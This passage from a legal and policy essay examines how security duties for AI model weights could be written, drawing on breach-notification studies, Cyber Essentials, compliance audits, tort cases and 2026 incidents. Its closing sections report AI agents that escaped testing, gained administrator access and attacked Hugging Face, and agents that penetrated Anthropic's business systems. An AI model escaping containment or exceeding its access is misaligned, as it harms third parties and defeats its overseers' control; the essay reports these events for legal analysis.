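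Thaw calls these notification laws "directive" because they exempt encrypted data. A company that encrypts its laptops doesn't have to announce losing one, so the laws push companies towards that particular control. His study therefore compares management-based duties to a strong incentive to encrypt, which is quite different from a list of controls like the one in Massachusetts.

Reported breaches rose until about the summer of 2008, as organisations learned that they had to report them, and then fell. They fell almost four times as fast in the previously unregulated sectors as in health and finance. Thaw takes this as evidence that the health and finance rules worked, because he argues that hospitals and banks had already fixed their easiest problems and had less room to improve. He concludes that combining such rules with breach notification laws may be up to four times as effective in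 the short term as notification alone.

Thaw's data don't support so strong a conclusion. A slow decline in breaches could mean that organisations were well protected or that they were slow to improve, and Thaw could not measure how many attacks each group faced. He measured the decline in numbers of breaches, not percentages, so the group with more breaches would show a steeper decline even if both improved at the same rate. The decline in health care and finance was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Thaw also found that moving the 2008 starting point could change the size of the gap, though not its direction. His breach data came from a volunteer database that seems to have relied mainly on news reports and public-records requests.

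Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler later cast doubt on the notification laws too, finding that the laws had little to no effect on security, according to SoS-VO's *Mason Research Reveals Massive Failures in US Cybersecurity Laws*. If Greenwood and Vaaler are right, something else explains much of the fall in breaches after 2008.

Thaw's interviews are more useful here than his statistics. In 2008 and 2009, he and his colleagues interviewed the heads of security at nine large organisations for about two hours each. Five named notification laws as an important influence without being specifically asked about them. One health-care organisation had encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time. Another security chief said that investment had shifted almost entirely to encryption ("If it moves, encrypt it") and away from defences against more sophisticated attacks. Thaw's criticism is that this secured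 one point while leaving others exposed.

The interviews also showed that the word "reasonable" made it hard for security chiefs to get money for better protection, because they couldn't show their managers that the law required it. Regulators mostly pursued companies with glaring failures, so a company with mediocre security could point out that nobody had punished its peers. A specific requirement gives the security team a much stronger argument for funding.

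Nine interviews are a small sample, and people who run security departments have an interest in keeping their discretion and getting bigger budgets. Still, both accounts are plausible for an AI developer. If a law required only encryption of stored weights, the developer would probably encrypt them quickly, but it might then have less money and attention for finding stray copies on test machines.

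### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme offers some evidence that listing controls improves security. The government-backed scheme, launched in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on users' access and protection against malware. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister said that certified organisations are 92 per cent less likely to make a claim on their insurance than those without a certificate, and concluded that the scheme was working.

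Much of the difference may come from which organisations choose to get certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, of the more than 5 million eligible. Some need one to win government contracts, but most firms can ignore the scheme. Those that volunteer probably already have someone who thinks about security and would have prevented some incidents without the certificate.

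The government's figure of 92 per cent fewer claims is compatible with the controls having a large or a small effect, depending on how careful the certified firms already were. Suppose, to use invented figures, that uncertified firms make 100 claims and the same number of certified firms make 8. If the certified firms would have made 100 claims without the controls, the controls prevented 92 per cent of them. If these firms were so careful that they would have made only 25 claims anyway, the controls prevented 68 per cent. If they would have made 10, the controls prevented 20 per cent.

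The bias could also run the other way, since firms that expect attacks may be keener to certify. An earlier figure of 80 per cent is based on a somewhat better comparison. *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), by the certification company CyberSmart, traces it to a 2023 government review and explains that it compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that have the same insurance policy. That removes differences in insurance cover but not in how careful the firms are. Certification also often comes with free insurance, and a firm that never chose its policy may be less likely to remember to claim on it.

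The government adds that organisations which require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents involving suppliers. This evidence is closer to a test of a compulsory list, because the suppliers had less choice. But a customer that demands certificates probably also checks its suppliers more carefully in other ways. A better study would follow the same suppliers before and after their customers imposed the requirement, and compare them with similar suppliers whose customers did not.

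The five controls probably have some effect, since attackers often get in through unpatched software and weak access controls. The insurance figures are decent evidence that basic controls help ordinary firms, but they are a poor measure of how much.

### Flaws that remain under full compliance

An organisation can follow a list completely and still have weak security. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three American security standards line by line to find such cases. They assumed that an organisation did exactly what the standard required, and they recorded a flaw only if all the researchers auditing that standard agreed on it. The table gives their results, and its last column is the sum of two of their categories.

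| Standard | What it protects | Controls | Flaws | Flaws from missing or unclear detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 41 |
| PCI DSS | Payment-card data | 851 | 46 | 39 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | The electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 20 |

The researchers found 148 flaws in the standards and rated 28 of them as high or extremely high risk. They asked four compliance specialists to review 49 of the flaws, including most of the serious ones. The specialists confirmed 36 from experience, thought 10 plausible and rejected 3. All four had seen auditors use the standards as literal checklists, even though NIST insists that nobody should use compliance programmes that way.

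Of the 148 flaws, 100 came from incomplete or ambiguous instructions. The payment-card standard, for example, required companies to correct weaknesses found in a penetration test but set no deadline. The tax standard required a review of access policies after any "significant change" without defining the term or naming who should do the review. Better drafting could fix many of these flaws by making the lists more specific. Fewer of the flaws fit the usual objection that lists are too rigid.

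Some rules discouraged good security. The payment-card standard had extra checks for companies that used automated monitoring, so a company worried about failing them might leave the monitoring out. The specialist on the electricity standard thought its fines, which could reach $1 million a day, had a similar effect. Companies could be fined for violations they had found and reported themselves, which gave them a reason not to look. A law on weights could avoid this by being more lenient about leaks that the developer discovers and promptly reports than about leaks that an inspector finds.

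Stevens and colleagues counted possible weaknesses, not break-ins, and did not compare organisations under a standard with organisations under none. They also read each document in isolation, and the electricity specialist objected that related standards covered some of the gaps. Two New York City officials likewise rejected two findings because the city already had safeguards beyond the standard. *Above and Beyond*, a follow-up by Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), studies organisations that add their own measures where a mandate seems to leave a gap. The 2020 study therefore shows that compliance isn't enough, but it doesn't show that lists do no good.

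### The Target breach

The retailer Target is the standard example of a company that passed a security audit and was then breached. Auditors certified in September 2013 that it complied with the payment-card standard, as Stevens and colleagues recount. In November, hackers used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter its network. They reached the tills and took data on about 40 million payment cards. Target's security software raised alarms, but the company did not act on them in time.

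The Target breach has at least three possible explanations, though people often cite it as proof that checklists fail. The standard may have omitted something important, the auditors may have certified a company that did not comply, or Target may have complied in September and stopped complying by November. The first would call for a better list, and the other two for better auditing. One breach isn't enough to show which explanation is right or how many companies avoided a breach because they followed the same standard.

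Organisations often let security slip between audits. A payment-card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that organisations often put off repairs, then assign one or two people full-time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A thief can attack during the rest of the year. Unannounced inspections and controls that report continuously, such as a meter on all data leaving a weight store, would make it harder to let security slip.

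The way the hackers moved through Target's network is also relevant to protecting weights. The payment-card standard concentrated on the part of a network that held card data, and Stevens and colleagues warned that this let a company neglect the neighbouring systems. A rule that covered only servers holding weights would have the same weakness, because an attacker could reach those servers through a contractor's account or an engineer's laptop, which the rule would not cover.

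### How lists go out of date

The tax standard required organisations to make staff change their passwords regularly. This was once normal advice, but it leads people to write new passwords down and leave them near their desks. Researchers had already criticised the practice by 2016, when the Internal Revenue Service issued the edition that Stevens and colleagues studied. Organisations that followed the rule may have been less secure than if the standard had never mentioned password changes.

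More often, a listed control is still useful but no longer covers the whole problem. The payment-card standard relied on antivirus software alone to stop malware, although several large breaches had shown that such software wasn't enough. It also restricted access to card data by one old type of web program but didn't cover newer programs that could reach the same data. Stevens and colleagues recommended replacing the program's name with the word "applications". A drafter can often make a rule last longer by describing what a tool does instead of naming it.

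Encryption rules have the same difficulty. Some notification laws defined encryption loosely or by the length of its key, the secret number that unlocks the data. Thaw pointed out that two versions of a file encrypted with Microsoft Office 2003 and stored on a lost laptop would probably have satisfied such definitions. The 128-bit key was long enough, but Microsoft had used the algorithm carelessly, so an attacker could break the encryption with little effort.

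### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A far more serious case emerged in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program's code would not remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

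Suppose a legislature had earlier enacted one of these two clauses on model weights:

> (a) A developer shall encrypt model weights, in storage and in transit, with algorithm X.
>
> (b) A developer shall encrypt model weights, in storage and in transit, with an algorithm that NIST currently approves for that use.

Suppose also that X, a hypothetical algorithm, turns out to be weak. Under clause (a), a developer that replaces X breaks the law until the legislature amends the clause. Legislators might not know they need to change it, because the people who understand the weakness are keeping it secret for good reasons. A careful developer could encrypt the weights twice, once with X and once with something stronger, but it would be keeping X only to comply with the law.

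Clause (b) works much better, because the duty changes as soon as NIST changes its list, but it still leaves a gap between the discovery and NIST's decision. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST had issued one statement by 4 December, which named no algorithms and gave no technical details. Until NIST withdraws its approval of X, a developer using X complies with clause (b), even if it discovered the weakness itself.

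A reasonableness standard could fill that gap for companies that know about the weakness, since courts consider what a company knew. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due sooner. Neither clause would have required this. A developer without inside knowledge has still had a public warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

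A rule could also require developers to be ready to replace a cryptographic algorithm, which would be useful whichever one failed next. The NSA's advice includes making an inventory of the public-key algorithms in use and dealing with equipment that nobody can update, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). A law on weights could require a similar inventory and give developers a fixed number of days to replace an algorithm once a named agency tells them to, in confidence if necessary.

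Writing the newest algorithms into a statute in response would be a mistake. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic reported no practical way to break them but, as Otto notes, was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI stress that this research is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported to the government.

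The findings also complicate RAND's idea of independent layers. Encrypted storage, signed code and a chip's proof of which program it is running all depend on cryptography. If two of those layers used the same algorithm, one newly discovered flaw in it could weaken both. A limit on data transfer set by a cable's physical capacity would be unaffected.

### How long updates take

Lists can be revised, as their defenders point out, but revision has been slow. The FTC took about seven years to go from first requesting comments on the Safeguards Rule to applying most of the new controls. The payment-card industry, which doesn't have to follow government procedures, was hardly faster. Its council issued version 3.2 of its standard in 2016 and version 4 in March 2022, and the last of the new requirements became mandatory in March 2025.

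Replacing cryptography takes even longer. NIST invited proposals for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. Otto reports that a 2026 executive order moved the federal government's deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030. Some of this time is useful, because cryptographers need years of attempted attacks before they trust an algorithm. But a law that waits for each stage will lag behind what the best companies can do.

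Whoever maintains a list also needs to hear about its faults. Stevens and colleagues found no clear channel for reporting the faults they had identified. They contacted the Internal Revenue Service nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The payment-card council's working group was more responsive and told them that its draft of version 4 already included one of their recommendations. An agency responsible for weight security could do better at little expense if it accepted reports all year and had to answer them.

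The other reply is to allow compensating controls, which works faster than revising the rule. A company covered by the outdated password rule could have offered multi-factor authentication instead of forced password changes. Clause (a) would be much less dangerous if it let a developer replace X with any algorithm at least as strong. Someone must still decide whether the substitute is good enough, but the listed control sets the level it has to reach.

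### Evidence about state attackers

Almost none of this evidence concerns the attackers people most fear will steal model weights. The *Cyber Essentials FAQs* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describe the scheme as a guard against "the most common cyber attacks". Insurance claims and breach reports also depend on someone noticing the theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's files without anyone noticing, the theft would be missing from both the insurance figures and Thaw's database.

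*Compliance Cautions* does report one finding about skilled attackers. The electricity standard required companies to keep security logs for 90 days, but sophisticated intruders can go undetected in a network for years. By the time anyone finds them, the records of how they got in would be gone. The specialist confirmed the problem and explained that many devices on the grid can store only limited logs, and that operators were reluctant to add a separate logging system because attackers could exploit it and inspectors could fine them over it.

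A legislature is unlikely to get good statistics on state theft of weights, but it can learn from engineering limits and from tests by hired attackers. A cable that can carry only one gigabyte a month limits a spy as much as a criminal, provided the data has no other way out. An elite team that spends six months looking for another way out gives better evidence about state attackers than any number of insurance claims by small businesses, though an intelligence service may have methods the team lacks.

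### Starting with principles

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues propose that lawmakers regulating frontier AI begin with high-level principles, have a regulator closely supervise how developers apply them, and quickly build up the regulator's expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

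These assumptions fit confidential computing on AI chips, which is new and which developers and chip makers understand better than any agency does. They fit multi-factor authentication, access logs and prompt patching much less well. There is little reason to wait before requiring these controls, since they are decades old and RAND's experts largely agreed about its two lowest security levels. Schuett and colleagues accept that the right level of detail can differ from one requirement to another.

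The detailed requirements may not arrive on time. The Safeguards Rule roughly followed the recommended path from general duties to listed controls, but took 19 years. The EU was much quicker because its AI Act set a deadline for the code that spells out the security duty. The Act became law in August 2024, and the code followed within a year. A law that begins with principles could likewise set a date by which the regulator must issue specific requirements.

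The proposal also depends heavily on close supervision. With few lawsuits to learn from, inspectors would have to compare developers' systems and see which controls withstand serious tests. If a legislature enacted the principles but did not fund the inspectors, developers' security chiefs would face the problem Thaw's interviewees described. They would have a duty to provide reasonable security but little to show their managers when asking for money.

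## How well does the data-security meaning of "reasonable" fit model weights?

Almost all decisions on what counts as "reasonable" security concern data such as card numbers and patient files, so an AI developer today would have to rely on those decisions for guidance. Their method, weighing a precaution against the risk it reduces, also works for model weights. But data-security law relies on identifiable victims and on experts with inside knowledge of many similar companies, and a case about stolen weights may have neither.

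### Who is injured

When a thief copies a hospital's patient file, the file identifies the people at risk, so the hospital can write to them and they can watch their bank accounts. A weights file usually doesn't identify anyone. The developer loses exclusive use of an expensive product, but other people are harmed only if someone uses the stolen model against them. Those people could be customers of a bank on another continent who have never heard of the developer.

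One of the strongest pressures on companies that hold personal data is the prospect of having to send thousands of embarrassing letters after a breach. A developer whose weights are stolen has nobody to notify except a government. The FRONTIER Act would put some of that pressure on developers, because its duty to report unauthorised access to weights applies even if nobody is hurt.

Weights sometimes contain personal data, because language models can memorise parts of their training text. Researchers have recovered names and contact details by prompting them. The European Data Protection Board concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should look at how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a model is not anonymous under that test, the GDPR's security duty and burden of proof apply to its weights.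 But that duty protects the people in the training data, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but had memorised no personal data.

### Who can sue

People harmed by the misuse of a stolen model could show an injury more easily than people whose records have merely leaked. A hospital that had to turn patients away for a week would not need to argue that fear of misuse counts as an injury, but it would have difficulty proving that the developer owed it a duty and caused the harm. Until someone misuses the model, however, few people outside the company have lost anything, so a government would normally have to bring any case about the theft itself.

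A business does resemble the victim of a data breach if it pays a developer to adapt a model using the business's own confidential records and leaves the adapted weights on the developer's servers. If a thief takes the weights, the business knows what it has lost, and it may have a contract that requires the developer to protect them.

State attorneys general have more options than private claimants. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. According to PPC Land (2026), the suit combines claims under a consumer-protection statute with claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office asserts authority to bring the common-law claims in the public interest. If courts agree, a state could sue a careless developer for negligence without a statute on weights, though negligence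 normally requires that someone has already been harmed. California's attorney general can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law even if nobody has lost money, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property.

In September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it broke California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In November, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five AI companies to halt further development, as reported in LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

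The computer-crime law lets the owner or lessee of the computers bring a civil suit. LASST does not own the computers that OpenAI's agents entered, so the court may have to decide whether LASST can sue. A group suing over stolen weights would be in a worse position, because the computers would belong to the developer it was suing.

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would seldom help a plaintiff after a theft of weights, because the developer would blame the thief instead of the model.

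### Section 5 without consumer data

Only injury to consumers counts under the FTC's unfairness test, not the developer's own loss or a foreign government's military gain. The FTC would have to show that weak protection of weights was likely to harm consumers, for example by making fraud easier.

Two decisions would help the FTC. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld liability for a website that let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the accounts. The victims of the resulting fraud included account holders who had never used the site, so injured consumers need not be the company's customers. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit also observed that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if hackers caused it more directly.

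The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle. Someone who steals card numbers almost certainly means to use them against the cardholders, but someone who steals a model may only want to build a better model. In LabMD, the commissioners addressed this problem by treating the disclosure of medical information as a harm in itself, but that reasoning doesn't apply to weights that contain nobody's data. The FTC would therefore have a fairly strong case if a criminal had used stolen weights to defraud people, but a weak one over the theft alone.

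It could avoid this problem by alleging deception if a developer had made false promises about its security. But a false promise counts as deceptive only if it is likely to affect consumers' decisions. A law firm choosing a model for confidential work may care how well the supplier guards its weights, but most users of a free chatbot have probably never thought about it.

### Tracing harm to a stolen model

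Suppose someone steals a developer's model weights, and a year later a criminal gang uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. To recover damages from the developer, the hospital has to prove that the gang used the stolen model, that the gang could not have done the same harm with a model anyone can download, and that the security control the developer lacked would have prevented the theft.

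The attack may not reveal which model the gang used. A developer can plant a fingerprint in its weights, such as a secret question that only its model answers in a particular way, but this works only if an investigator can put the question to the gang's copy. Showing that the stolen model made a difference will often be harder still, because if freely available models were nearly as capable, the developer could argue that the gang would have managed without the stolen one. That argument would fail for a model far more capable than any published one, and such models most need protection.

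Invented figures show how the uncertainty adds up. Suppose the evidence makes the first point 80 per cent likely, the second 70 per cent and the third 80 per cent, and that the points are independent. The chance that all three are true is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 45 per cent.

A civil claimant must show that its case is more likely true than not. Jurors usually decide each point separately, so the hospital could still win, but a developer's lawyer would stress how many points must all be true for the claim to succeed. A legislature could make the claim easier to prove by having courts presume that a missing listed control contributed to the theft unless the developer proves otherwise.

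Even then, the developer would reply that the thief is to blame. American courts do not always accept this argument. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a company had left an unlocked bulldozer on top of a mesa. Young men who had been drinking started it at night, could not stop it and abandoned it, and it ran downhill into property and people. The California Supreme Court held that the owner could be liable, although a year earlier it had refused to hold a motorist responsible for what a thief did with her car. A bulldozer in the wrong hands is much more dangerous than a car, and a claimant could say the same of a frontier model. The developer would answer that its thief, unlike the young men, was a skilled criminal who meant to do harm.

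The lawsuits over the September 2001 attacks are a closer parallel in this respect. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against airlines and airport security companies by people who were hurt on the ground or whose relatives died there. He held that the companies owed them a duty to screen passengers carefully, even though terrorists had deliberately flown the planes into buildings.

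*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND report (Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey), concludes that careless AI developers already face substantial liability under existing law. It also finds considerable uncertainty about how courts will treat misuse by third parties, and says that states may differ. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a thief's crime would shield it from liability, but victims can't count on compensation either.

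### Proving custom among a few secretive companies

In Patco, the customer's expert knew how the bank's competitors used the same software because those competitors were her clients. An expert on weight security would have trouble learning how other frontier developers protect their weights, because developers have good reasons to hide the details from attackers and rivals. The people who know those details best are current employees, or former employees with confidentiality agreements.

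A claimant could ask the court to order rival developers to hand over their security records. The rivals would resist, and a judge who granted the request would probably let only lawyers and experts see the records. The evidence might then settle that one case without other developers learning anything about industry practice. Published safety frameworks help a little. A developer that promises two-person approval for exports is at least showing that the control is practical, though the promise doesn't prove that the developer keeps it.

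Industry custom is also unstable with so few companies. If three out of five developers use a control and one of them drops it, most developers no longer use it.

An agency could solve much of this by collecting the facts in confidence and publishing how many developers use each control, without naming them. Courts would then have evidence of custom that no claimant could gather alone. Attackers might learn something from a figure such as "two of five developers have no hardware limit on outgoing data", so the agency might have to withhold the most sensitive results. The agency could also tell each developer privately where its security fell behind that of the others.

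### The costs and benefits of one control

A cost-benefit test needs no industry custom. Suppose a control costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. It is worth its cost if

0.02 × loss > $20 million,

which means a loss above $1 billion. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million, and would cost the developer and everyone else together $10 billion. The table also shows a much less effective control at the same price. All the figures are invented.

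| Yearly chance of theft | Loss counted | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 4% to 2% | $500 million, developer only | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| Falls from 4% to 2% | $10 billion, including outsiders | $200 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Falls from 4% to 3.9% | $500 million, developer only | $500,000 | $20 million | No |
| Falls from 4% to 3.9% | $10 billion, including outsiders | $10 million | $20 million | No |

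A developer that counts only its own losses would be making a sound business decision if it rejected the first control. When losses to other people are included, the same control is worth ten times its cost. The less effective control isn't worth its cost in either calculation, and would be justified only if the loss exceeded $20 billion. So a claimant who argues that a developer should have bought a particular control can't rely on an enormous possible harm alone, and also has to show that the control would have worked.

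The Sedona Conference's test leaves out harm that the law would not compensate, so its result depends heavily on whose losses qualify. Suppose that, of the $9.5 billion lost by outsiders, $9.2 billion is purely financial and falls under the economic loss rule. The court would then count only $800 million, including the developer's own loss. The benefit of the better control would fall to $16 million a year, and the developer could lawfully leave the control out. A legislature that wants developers to consider the whole danger should therefore write that into the duty instead of relying on what negligence law compensates.

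The probabilities are harder to establish than the losses. Suppose five developers go three years without a theft. If each faced a 4 per cent chance of theft a year, a clean record would happen 54 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, it would happen 74 per cent of the time. A judge could learn little from the record about which figure is right, even though the case for the control depends on the difference between them. The judge would learn more if a hired team attacked the system with the control and then without it.

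### Can reasonable care require stopping a state?

On one view, a duty of reasonable security cannot require developers to protect model weights from foreign governments. Nobody expects a bank to build a vault that would withstand an army, and defending companies against foreign governments is normally their own government's job. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could defend against the most capable states, and a court should not call a company careless for failing to do the impossible.

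The opposite view, adopted in SB 1047, starts from the usual meaning of "reasonable", which is taking worthwhile precautions rather than guaranteeing success. State hackers also use stolen passwords and bribed employees, and a company can make both less useful at moderate cost. Foreign spying is foreseeable too, since developers themselves often warn about it.

The second view is more convincing, provided courts judge the developer's precautions rather than the outcome. A developer should have to justify omitting a measure that would have made a state's attack much harder, but it should not be held liable merely because the attack succeeded. The EU's highest court takes the same approach to breaches of personal data.

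A negligence claim can be harder to win when the thief is a state. Suppose the better control in the table helps stop criminals and dishonest employees but would hardly slow a foreign intelligence service. A developer that leaves it out is careless, because it should have guarded against the criminals. But if an intelligence service then steals the weights, a victim's negligence claim would probably fail for lack of causation, because the control would have made little difference. A regulator with power to penalise inadequate security before a theft would not have to prove that the control would have stopped the intelligence service.

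Some models may be so dangerous that no available security is good enough. Negligence law handles this poorly, because courts usually ask how carefully someone carried out an activity and seldom whether they should have done it at all. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, as courts already treat blasting with explosives. The developer would then be liable for the resulting harm even if it had been careful. A developer that could not protect a model would have a reason not to train it, although that reason weakens if the possible damage is more than the company could pay. For such cases, Weil suggests punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse.

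### Two incidents at AI companies

Two incidents in October 2026 show how a reasonableness clause and a list would apply in practice. Neither company reported a loss of weights.

Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's rules for outside researchers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the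 same day, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026).

In the other case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, accusing him of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

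The table applies a clause like SB 1047's and the illustrative list of four controls (register, two-person approval, traffic limit and log).

| | Intrusion at Anthropic | Alleged recording at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonableness clause | Could someone have gone on from the business systems to the weights, and was the monitoring fast enough? | Could the recording have revealed passwords or security plans, and should the company have searched the room? |
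| List of four controls | No sign of a violation | No sign of a violation |

Under the list, an inspector would have little reason to investigate either incident, since none of the four controls covers sales software or conference rooms. That may be the right result, because the weights stayed where they were. But an attacker who can read employees' messages may learn who approves exports of weights and how to impersonate them. A reasonableness clause would let the inspector ask about that risk, though experts might again disagree about the answer.

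A longer list could cover the Anthropic case more directly. For example, it could forbid any connection from business systems to servers that hold weights, and require an outside team to try to reach those servers from an ordinary sales account. Cathedral's agents had in effect carried out the first half of that test. To address the recording device, the list could require regular searches of rooms where staff discuss weight security, as governments search rooms where officials discuss secrets. Requiring this of every meeting room would be excessive.

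The speed of the Anthropic intrusion matters for both kinds of duty. A rule giving staff until the next working day to check an alert might have seemed strict a few years ago, but agents that need less than 12 hours could finish before anyone looked. A court applying a reasonableness standard could take this speed into account immediately.

Data-protection law would treat the Anthropic intrusion differently from a law on model weights. The agents reached pay records and job-offer details, which are personal data under the GDPR. California's section 1798.81.5 might not apply, because pay records alone are not on its list of protected information. Under a law on weights, the same intrusion would be at most a warning that the agents got closer to the weights than they should have.

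### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack may produce the first American ruling on how carefully a frontier developer must control its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took roughly 17,600 hostile actions. OpenAI has told Bonta that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

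The suit relies first on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says the promises of closely monitored tests in secure environments were misleading. According to Headwaters Wire, he also alleges that the company never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. The other theory is public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community, such as polluting a river. The alleged nuisance is the danger that unsafe testing creates for anyone with an internet-connected computer.

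He wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, repayment of gains, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. The maximum penalty for both defendants together is $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counts as one violation, but $88 million if each of the 17,600 hostile actions does. A legislature that attaches a penalty to weight security should define what counts as one violation, because a single theft might involve one file, ten servers or a million packets of data.

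OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company unfairly over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). His argument resembles a defence based on industry custom. It may persuade a court that the problem is hard, but if every developer ran similar tests with too little monitoring, a court could find them all careless.

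OpenAI also says it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). California's rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Bonta might still be able to use the improvements to show that better monitoring was feasible.

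Wells reports that Bonta rejected the idea at a press conference that OpenAI could "pass off the blame to machines". Bryan Choi similarly argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that negligence law usefully directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems. A court taking this approach would examine who approved the tests and who was supposed to watch them. After a theft of weights, it could also examine who approved each copy.

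What developers can learn about reasonable safeguards from a ruling will depend on which theory succeeds. If the court finds only that OpenAI misled the public, other developers will learn to make more cautious promises. Under the unfairness and nuisance theories, the judge would probably have to consider what better monitoring would have cost and how much danger it would have removed. Some California courts judge unfairness to consumers by the same three-part test as the FTC, and a public nuisance has to be an unreasonable interference with the public's rights.

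Such a ruling would be useful for weights because many of the controls that contain models also help prevent theft, including limits on outgoing traffic, isolated test networks and constant monitoring. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. A person or model with that kind of access might also be able to reach weights. In his newsletter, Bonta said the suit was about OpenAI "failing to keep its models secure", according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*.

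The comparison is limited because Hugging Face is an identifiable victim with its own records of the attack, and nobody disputes whose agents were responsible. A victim of stolen weights may have no such records, and responsibility may be disputed. An early ruling might also decide only whether the conduct Bonta alleges would be illegal, and a San Francisco trial court's decision would not bind other judges. If OpenAI settles, the injunction may be the most informative document. Bonta would have to choose between a general promise to test models safely, which a court might struggle to enforce, and specific terms, such as how quickly staff must respond when an agent leaves its test environment.
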